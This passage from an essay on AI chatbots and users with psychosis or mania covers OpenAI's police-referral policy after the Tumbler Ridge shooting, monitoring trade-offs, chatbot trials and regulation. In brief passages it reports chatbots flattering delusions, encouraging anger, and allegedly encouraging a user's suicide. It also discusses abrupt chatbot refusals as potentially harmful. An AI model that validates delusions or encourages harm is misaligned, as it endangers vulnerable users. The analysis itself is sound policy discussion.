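O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers in June 2025 had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. The letter also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered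 only after her name became public. Closing the first account therefore did not stop her from using ChatGPT or alert anyone who could visit her.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister then asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these allegations.

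By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them all. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She found that OpenAI had not shown that a US law against disclosing electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling describes a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". This does not establish that Van Rootselaar was psychotic, and most people with psychosis never seriously harm anyone.

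### Should the duty extend to AI companies?

Lior argues that the reasoning in *Tarasoff* could apply to AI companies. That reasoning depends on special knowledge of a danger, combined with some responsibility for the dangerous person. An AI company may have that knowledge because its software flags conversations and its staff read some of them. A court could then ask whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

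Lior adds that warning others should be easier for a company than for a therapist, who has to break a professional promise of confidentiality. This part of the argument is weak because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and the law's poor protection of those conversations does not justify protecting them even less.

Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife was killed at the school, has made a similar argument in court. He argues that California's rule for psychotherapists applies because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That may defeat a claim based on the therapists' statute, but it does not address Lior's proposal that courts recognise a new duty. The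 judge has not yet ruled on the point.

Lior accepts that even trained therapists predict violence poorly and that users often write about violence with no identifiable victim. Lior also accepts that a broad duty would encourage companies to monitor all users and could give governments a great deal of private information. It might also tempt companies to stop monitoring conversations, though Lior expects courts to reject ignorance as an excuse. Lior therefore proposes a narrow duty that applies mainly to conversations that software has already flagged.

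A Florida case from 2026 fits this narrow duty well. A 25-year-old man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where she spent her time. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the local police checked that she was safe and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had claimed to have bought guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none. The woman was identifiable and the threats were specific, so the report was justified whether or not he was armed.

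Lior would also consider extending the duty to cases of self-harm. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to take his own life. According to the complaint, the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. *Tarasoff* is less helpful when users may harm themselves, because there is no outside victim to warn. Lior suggests that users might name an emergency contact.

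### Why detection is difficult

A company can act on a warning only if it can find it among very many ordinary conversations. For illustration, OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% would mean 700 people in psychosis or mania among one million users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would produce 630 correct alerts and 9,993 false ones, so only about 6% of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, about 39% would be correct.

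In general, if a proportion *p* of users are ill, and the detector catches a proportion *s* of them and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the rest, the proportion of alerts that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more false alerts than correct ones. The table adds two more invented examples. One assumes that 10 users in a million are planning serious violence. The other concerns 1,000 patients with the same history as the woman in case A, about 12% of whom would become manic within a year. If each episode lasted four months, about 40 would be manic at any time.

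| People monitored | Looking for | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | Psychosis or mania | 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 1 million users | Psychosis or mania | 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 1 million users | Planned serious violence | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 patients like the woman in case A | Mania | 1% | 36 | 9.6 | 79% |

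The same software could therefore be useful in a clinic but unreliable among the general public. The clinic also has a nurse who knows its patients and can phone them.

People can check alerts before anyone acts on them, but this takes a lot of work. With the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025, even the better detector would produce about 1.3 million alerts a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 2,700 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

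Reviewers may not be able to tell who is ill. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality are no danger to anyone. Software that compared a user's messages over several weeks might do better than software that assessed each message separately, but it would have to store and analyse more private information about the user.

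### What an alert could lead to

How accurate an alert needs to be depends on the response it triggers. If 6% of alerts are correct, there are about 16 false alerts for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps an ill user at least 16 times as much as it harms a user who is well. Asking about sleep could easily meet this standard, but sending armed police almost never would.

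The responses below run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Response | Certainty needed | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply, for example by praising less and asking about sleep | Low | None, if the company explains in general terms that the chatbot does this |
| Suggest a break | Low | None, because the user can ignore it |
| Offer a helpline | Low, but higher if the offer interrupts the conversation | None |
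| Contact a person chosen beforehand | Moderate, after a trained person has checked | Given in advance, and easy to withdraw |
| Tell a clinician | Moderate, because the clinician can assess the patient before acting | Given in advance, except where a serious danger would justify breaking confidentiality |
| Call the police | High, with a credible danger of serious harm soon | None, but users should know the policy before they start |

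Changing the reply is the only response here that the user might not notice. That makes it gentle, but it could become manipulative if the company used it to steer people's opinions. The chatbot should change its replies only in ways that a careful chatbot might for anyone. An abrupt refusal to continue is not a mild response. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult, and cite evidence that patients tend to do worse when therapy ends prematurely, but they do not claim this proves that chatbot refusals are harmful.

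OpenAI already uses most of these responses. ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use, and it offers local helplines. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend, relative or carer as a "trusted contact", who must accept the role. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, without quoting the chat.

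This procedure respects the user, who chooses the contact, is told about the alert first and can remove the contact at any time. However, it covers only self-harm. The man in case C could write about his mission every evening, and the woman in case B could plan her company until dawn, without triggering an alert. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI was working on detecting risks such as sleep deprivation, which would be more useful in case B. An alert about mania would also need different consent, because the woman might be happy for her sister to hear that she was in danger, but not that she was up late planning a business.

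The procedure for teenagers is older and notifies a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, so the teenager does not need to choose a contact. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts had failed. Parents who rely on the alerts may stop checking for themselves, as may relatives who assume that a clinic is watching.

OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to *Our commitment to community safety*. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge whether the threshold is right, the public would also need to know how many conversations staff reviewed, how many referrals the police considered justified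 and what happened to the people concerned. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

OpenAI's procedure for trusted contacts does not involve a psychiatrist, although a user could perhaps persuade one to be the contact. A clinic that supplies its own chatbot can have it alert staff, but the clinic then takes on a new legal risk. If the woman in case B typed a threat against her sister and nobody read it, a court might have to decide whether the clinic should have known about it. This is another reason to decide in advance which messages staff will read and how soon.

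### The case against monitoring

In 2025 OpenAI mentioned in a long blog post that staff read some conversations and might pass threats to the police. Many users were furious, as Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Users lost trust partly because they learned about the practice so late, which a company can avoid by explaining it when people sign up.

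A clear explanation would still discourage some people from writing honestly. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. A man with such thoughts might be too ashamed to tell a doctor, and if he feared a visit from the police he would not tell a chatbot either. He would lose a chance to learn that the thoughts are common and treatable. Someone who was actually planning violence could avoid company monitoring by running a model on his own computer.

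The lawyer Michael Geist (2026) makes a broader objection in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He argues that if the law forced companies to report suspicious conversations at a low threshold, the same rule would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, and innocent people would face police investigations. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only closing her account, but he would start by requiring companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, describes another proposal discussed after the shooting, under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone called the police. This could reduce false reports, although more strangers would read private messages.

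Contact with the police can be dangerous for someone who is psychotic, because they may not understand an officer's instructions or may think the officer is part of a plot. Morrin and colleagues recount the death of a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in an encounter with police in April 2025, after ChatGPT told him he should be angry. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had called the police, but a referral could end the same way. Where nobody else is at risk, contacting a relative or a mental health crisis team is nearly always better than contacting the police.

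Monitoring is hardest to justify to a patient who already fears being watched. Like the pill with a sensor, monitoring would make part of his fear true, and hiding it from him would give him good reason for distrust. If the man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning his water were notified that a reviewer had read his conversation, he might stop talking to both the chatbot and his clinic.

A clinic that keeps monitoring optional can also show a patient, while he is well, the exact wording of any alert. A company that has never met him cannot do this, but it can rely as far as possible on responses that do not require a person to read his messages, such as a less flattering reply or a question about how he has been sleeping.

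## Whether to offer, restrict or withhold such systems

A clinic could respond promptly to every alert and still be wrong to offer a chatbot. Whether to offer one depends partly on evidence of benefit, which is very limited for people with psychosis or mania, and partly on how far adults are entitled to take risks with their own health.

### Unmet need and patients' own reports

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* reports that over 70% of people with mental disorders get no professional treatment, and Garcia and colleagues report that some rural parts of the United States have more than 30,000 patients for every psychiatrist. In HCPLive's *AI in Psychiatry Raises Ethics Questions With Dominic Sisti, PhD* (2026), Sisti, an ethicist at Penn Medicine, interprets the heavy use of general-purpose chatbots for therapy as a sign of this shortage. However, the shortage is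 not evidence that chatbots can treat mental disorders.

Patients who have tried chatbots give mixed reports. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 patients on their first visit to a German psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026. About 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health and generally rated it positively. However, of the 121 who said they had used one in a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful.

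The survey probably missed people whom a chatbot had helped enough that they didn't need the clinic, and people in acute psychosis, who would probably have gone to a psychiatric hospital. The clinic mainly treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders, trauma and physical symptoms linked to distress, so the results may not apply to psychosis or mania.

Trials are better evidence than patients' impressions, but most tested older programs. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, examined 14 reviews and found signs of short-term benefit, though they consider the evidence inconclusive. One of those reviews covered 15 trials in people aged 12 to 25. In 12 of them the chatbot chose from replies that people had written in advance, and only one trial focused on people with a clinical diagnosis.

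### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a chatbot built on a large language model tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. They had further trained the model on expert-selected therapy dialogues. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

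National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the main results. The table shows how much more the Therabot group improved than the waiting-list group. Depression is measured in points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The other results are effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), which express the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Symptom | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
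|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Anxiety | *d* = 0.84 | *d* = 0.79 |
| Concern about weight | *d* = 0.82 | *d* = 0.63 |

Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large. If improvements follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average Therabot user improved more than about 79% of the people on the waiting list did. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials compare Therabot with another activity or with the same amount of ordinary therapy. The participants were also unusually well educated and had volunteered to try an AI.

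More importantly for a clinic, staff in the trial checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent 260 messages each on average, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. That rate is low, but it only includes replies that looked wrong to the staff. An encouraging reply about a user's new company might have looked fine to them even if she was becoming manic.

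The trial's researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and people in treatment for active suicidality, according to its registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. They would therefore have turned away the woman in case A, even though she had been well for a year and a half. A later study of Therabot, for people who have problems with cannabis as well as depression or anxiety, also excludes people with current psychosis, according to the trial listing site TrialX.

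Other trials of generative chatbots have mostly studied similar groups. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, for example, recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. No trial of a generative chatbot as a treatment for psychosis or mania seems to have reported results. In *Large Language Models for Individualized Psychoeducational Tools for Psychosis*, Yilanli, McKay and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer by assessing the quality of answers from GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, to 20 common questions from a first-episode psychosis programme. Their study can show whether the information is sound, but not how a patient would interpret it while psychotic.

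### An app for people with schizophrenia

The trial of an app called Motivista (formerly CT-155) shows that researchers can test software on people with schizophrenia. On 30 July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the app as a prescription treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and social withdrawal. It is the first treatment the agency has authorised specifically for these symptoms, according to *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026).

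The FDA's clearance summary (2026) describes Motivista as a 16-week course of 44 lessons and 17 goals, with daily check-ins and personalised messages, and does not mention generative AI. Motivista is not a generative chatbot, so its makers could review the lessons before any patient saw them.

The trial randomly assigned 457 adults to Motivista or to a control app that took up a similar amount of their attention. After 16 weeks, scores on an interview about motivation and pleasure had improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control. Kuntz gives the effect size as 0.36, less than half of Therabot's for anxiety. The Motivista trial had a much stricter comparison and treated a different illness, so this difference doesn't mean that Therabot works better.

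Participants had to be on a stable dose of medication, and the researchers excluded people with prominent delusions or hallucinations, current mania or a recent risk of suicide. One man using Motivista had two brief worsenings of his psychosis. The investigator judged them possibly related to the app because of their timing, while the company attributed them to the normal course of his illness. Neither was serious. Seven participants using Motivista and four using the control app reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but these numbers are too small to show whether the app made a difference.

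The trial supports offering structured software to stable patients with schizophrenia, but not open-ended conversation or the use of any app during acute psychosis.

### Withholding chatbots from people with severe mental illness

A cautious clinic could refuse to offer a chatbot to anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish records study, considers chatbots risky for both groups. Nobody has shown that a generative chatbot benefits these patients, and the possible harms include a long hospital stay. The woman in case A would also lose very little, since a paper or scripted diary would serve her purpose.

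If the clinic declines to supply a chatbot because the product is untested, it is not being paternalistic. It has not overridden the patient's choice, just as a doctor does not override a patient's choice by declining to prescribe an unproven drug. The patient can still use another chatbot at home. If the clinic forbade this and threatened to stop treating her if she did it, that would be hard paternalism, because she has capacity and knows the risk.

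In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge might collapse and still wants to cross, others should only warn him. Mill made an exception for anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly. That is a fair description of mania, so switching off conversation for a few days would be soft paternalism if a doctor had found that the woman in case B lacked capacity. The argument justifies a pause and an assessment, but not a permanent ban on everyone with her diagnosis.

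A refusal could also do harm by sending patients to a worse product. Let *q* be the proportion of refused patients who would use a general-purpose chatbot instead, *g* the average harm from that chatbot, and *c* the average harm from the clinic's own. Refusing everyone leads to an average harm of *qg* per patient, and offering the clinic's chatbot to everyone leads to *c*. Refusing is therefore safer only if

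*qg* < *c*.

If 30% of refused patients would use a general-purpose chatbot, as in the German survey, refusing would be safer unless that chatbot were more than about 3.3 times as harmful as the clinic's. This rough calculation ignores any benefits and assumes that patients who accept the clinic's chatbot stop using others, which many might not. It still shows why the clinic should ask which chatbots a patient already uses before refusing her.

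Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, recommend harm reduction for people whose chatbot use has become a concern. Clinicians would agree limits on use with patients and help them sleep properly again, cut down on any drug use and have more contact with other people. For the patient in case B, this could mean no chatbot after ten at night and dinner with her sister twice a week. The plan is easier to enforce if the clinic controls the chatbot, but it could also help a patient who refuses to give up ChatGPT and would probably hide her use if it were banned.

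### Offering them only under clinical supervision

Many clinicians favour supervised use. Kahlon and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association recommends using chatbots only to support a qualified therapist. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Sisti also wants a human involved whenever a chatbot suggests treatment.

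"Supervision" can mean anything from reading every reply to signing a form once a year. The Therabot trial supports closer supervision. If 100 patients each sent 260 messages over four weeks, and a nurse spent ten seconds on each message and its reply, she would need about 72 hours, or 18 hours a week. A service that is short of nurses may not be able to spare that time, which is roughly half of a full-time job.

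Even this would not have protected the woman in case B overnight. Staff in the Therabot trial checked replies after participants had received them, which worked when staff could contact the person and correct a mistake. If the chatbot praised her company at two in the morning and a nurse read the conversation at nine, the woman might already have paid a deposit on an office. For a patient with a history of mania, limiting what the chatbot can do at night is probably more useful than reading more of its replies the next day.

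Requiring supervision also excludes people who have no clinician, some of whom need help most. A strict rule would deny a purpose-built chatbot to a depressed man who lives three hours from the nearest clinic, while leaving him free to confide in a general-purpose one. A remote service could supervise several hundred such people and telephone those who seemed to be getting worse. This would be weaker than ordinary care, but probably safer than leaving them alone with a product not designed for them.

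The case for supervision is strongest when a clinic offers the chatbot, because the clinic has chosen the product, knows the patient's history and can see her in person. Requiring supervision for all chatbot use would be impossible to enforce, and it would treat even conversations people have out of loneliness as medical events.

### Leaving adults free to choose

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American writer on disability, defended what he called the "dignity of risk". He argued that people with intellectual disabilities lose part of an ordinary life when others protect them from every danger. The same is true of people with mental illness. The woman in case A may drink wine, fly overnight to another continent or start a company. Each of these could disrupt her sleep and help bring on mania. Her psychiatrist can advise her against them but has no authority to forbid them while she is well, and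 it would be odd to treat a chatbot more strictly.

This argument convincingly defends her freedom to use chatbots, but it does not show that companies may sell them in any condition they like. She can choose to fly overnight without having to inspect the plane's engines first. Most users cannot find out how strongly a chatbot will agree with a delusion, so a minimum safety standard would take away little that they had knowingly chosen.

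The argument is also weaker for the man in case C, who did not know about the risk. Warning him would respect his freedom, but within weeks he might be unable to recognise that the warning applied to him.

Other people also bear some of the risk. If the woman spends the family's savings while manic, her husband and children lose money they never agreed to risk. Her relatives therefore have a fair claim to be heard when she makes her plans, but the risk to them doesn't justify banning chatbots, since people can ruin their families in many legal ways.

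### Exclusion from trials, and free versions

The Dartmouth researchers had good reason to exclude people with psychosis or bipolar disorder from their first trial of Therabot, because nobody knew how often it would make mistakes. But if researchers exclude these patients from every later trial too, nobody will have tested chatbots on the people at greatest risk, who can download them anyway.

A label could at least warn clinics that a system has been tested in adults with depression but not in people who have had mania. A company that wanted to remove this warning would first have to run a trial in such patients.

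Poverty and schizophrenia did not prevent people from taking part in the Motivista trial, a four-month study of software, which is evidence against some of the usual excuses for leaving such patients out. About 80% of participants were unemployed, and nearly two-thirds had an annual income below $25,000, but they opened the app they had been given on well over half of the days.

However, the regulator partly repeated the problem with younger patients. The trial included only four people aged 18 to 21, so the FDA relied largely on results from older adults when it cleared the app for that group. In its summary, the agency acknowledges that schizophrenia most often begins around this age, and recommends clinical monitoring and involving caregivers. Relying on older adults' results may be reasonable for lessons that are the same for every patient. It would be much riskier for a chatbot, because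 insight is usually poorest early in the illness and older patients might interpret the same reply quite differently.

Safety also depends on what patients can afford. In the August 2025 tests with single messages, ChatGPT's free version did worst. If that pattern continues, people who cannot afford a therapist will also get the chatbot most likely to go along with a delusion. Charging for a model that recognises psychosis is much harder to defend than charging for longer conversations or better pictures. If running the better model for everyone is too expensive, the company could at least switch to it when a conversation shows signs of psychosis or mania.

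### Certification in stages

Garcia and colleagues propose certifying chatbots in four stages, an approach they call Dynamic Contextual Certification. Each certificate covers a chatbot's safety for only one use in one context, such as practising therapy exercises with mildly anxious adults whom a clinician sees every week.

1. In a pilot, a few patients at low risk use the chatbot under close clinical supervision. Patients and clinicians report problems, and the researchers keep records of the conversations. Their aim is to find out where the chatbot starts to fail, as well as whether it helps.
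2. Researchers then try it with neighbouring groups, for example moving from patients with depression to patients who have both depression and anxiety. Trained staff watch for misunderstandings. Success with mild anxiety would not justify use in psychosis, which would need its own tests.
3. If the results are good across enough groups, clinics can use the chatbot more widely, and companies may be able to sell it directly to the public. This applies only to the uses and groups already tested. Records must allow investigators to reconstruct a failure afterwards, as flight recorders do after a plane crash.
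4. Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the chatbot. A major update, a new group of patients or evidence of an unexpected harm leads to a new assessment, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate for some or all uses.

The scheme fits the woman's case well. Suppose a regulator certified a chatbot as a mood diary for adults with bipolar disorder who had been well for a year. The certification would cover her in case A but not in case B, although the person and the product are the same. The clinic would have a clear reason to reassess her as soon as she became manic or began to use the diary as a business adviser.

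Certification in stages would be slow, partly because small pilots cannot rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A pilot of 30 patients with no such harm is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 patients, none of them harmed. Even a 1% risk of a first psychotic episode would be too high for a mood diary.

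Updates make these systems harder to evaluate, because a company could easily replace the underlying model before researchers had finished testing the old one. A clinic could ask for a fixed version, but would then miss improvements. One compromise would be to run a standard set of difficult conversations on each new version and repeat the trial with patients only if the replies had changed substantially. This would save time, though the standard conversations might not reveal a new kind of mistake.

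Patients would lose some privacy under the scheme, because investigators cannot reconstruct a failure without records. Garcia and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how best to correct a large model after it fails, because its internal workings are hard to interpret.

The most serious objection is that caution delays help. People with psychosis would probably come last in the sequence, so they might wait years for a chatbot that could have helped them. Garcia and colleagues reply that a premature launch could damage trust in medicine for a long time, even among people whom the chatbot never harmed. This is plausible, but the delay still harms some patients. A regulator could shorten it by starting small, well-supervised trials with stable psychotic patients once the first pilot had gone well, without waiting for trials in every milder condition.

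The scheme also applies only to products that need a certificate. General-purpose chatbots have already reached the public, including people with psychosis, without going through the earlier stages. If certification applied only to companies that acknowledged offering treatment, it would slow the more careful ones and have no effect on the others.

### What regulators have chosen

Illinois has taken the strictest approach of these regulators. Its August 2025 law prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The professional may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law rests on the assumption that clients cannot reliably judge whether an AI therapist is good enough, and that informed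 consent does not solve this problem. States make the same assumption when they require human therapists to have a licence, so it does not single out people with mental illness.

The Illinois law is weak because it depends on what a company claims to offer. Residents can still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot that isn't advertised as therapy. The law may therefore remove products that psychologists helped design while barely affecting chatbots designed without them. It does protect patients from clinics that want to replace their therapists with software, a real danger where therapists are scarce.

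Other states rely more on informing users. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users during long conversations that no human is replying, and to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Utah's disclosure rule depends on adults judging well once they have the facts, while New York's reminders also cover users who may forget. Neither measure would do much for the man in case C, who already knows he is talking to a chatbot.

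The US FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In November 2025 a committee of outside experts advised it on generative AI devices for mental health, of which it had authorised none. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, asking how it should assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

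The FDA's existing approach, as its clearance of Motivista shows, assumes that the agency decides whether the evidence is good enough, a clinician decides whether the app suits the patient, and the patient decides whether to use it. This avoids relying entirely on the patient's judgement but still lets her refuse. Although the FDA compared Motivista with an app it had already cleared for depression, it also considered a new trial in people with schizophrenia, which is close to what Garcia and colleagues want. Monitoring after sale would matter more for a chatbot because its replies, unlike Motivista's lessons, can change in response to a delusion.

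In Britain, software generally counts as a medical device if the company that makes it intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat an illness. Regulators judge that intention from the company's instructions and advertising as well as from what the product does. A company that promises to treat depression therefore faces stricter rules than one that promises companionship. This approach relies on users not expecting treatment from a product sold as a companion, which is doubtful because of therapeutic misconception.

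Slingshot AI, an American company, has withdrawn its mental health chatbot, Ash, from Britain. British users who lost access to Ash could still turn to ChatGPT, so if Ash was unsafe for some of them, the withdrawal protected those users only if they stopped using chatbots for support or found a safer one.
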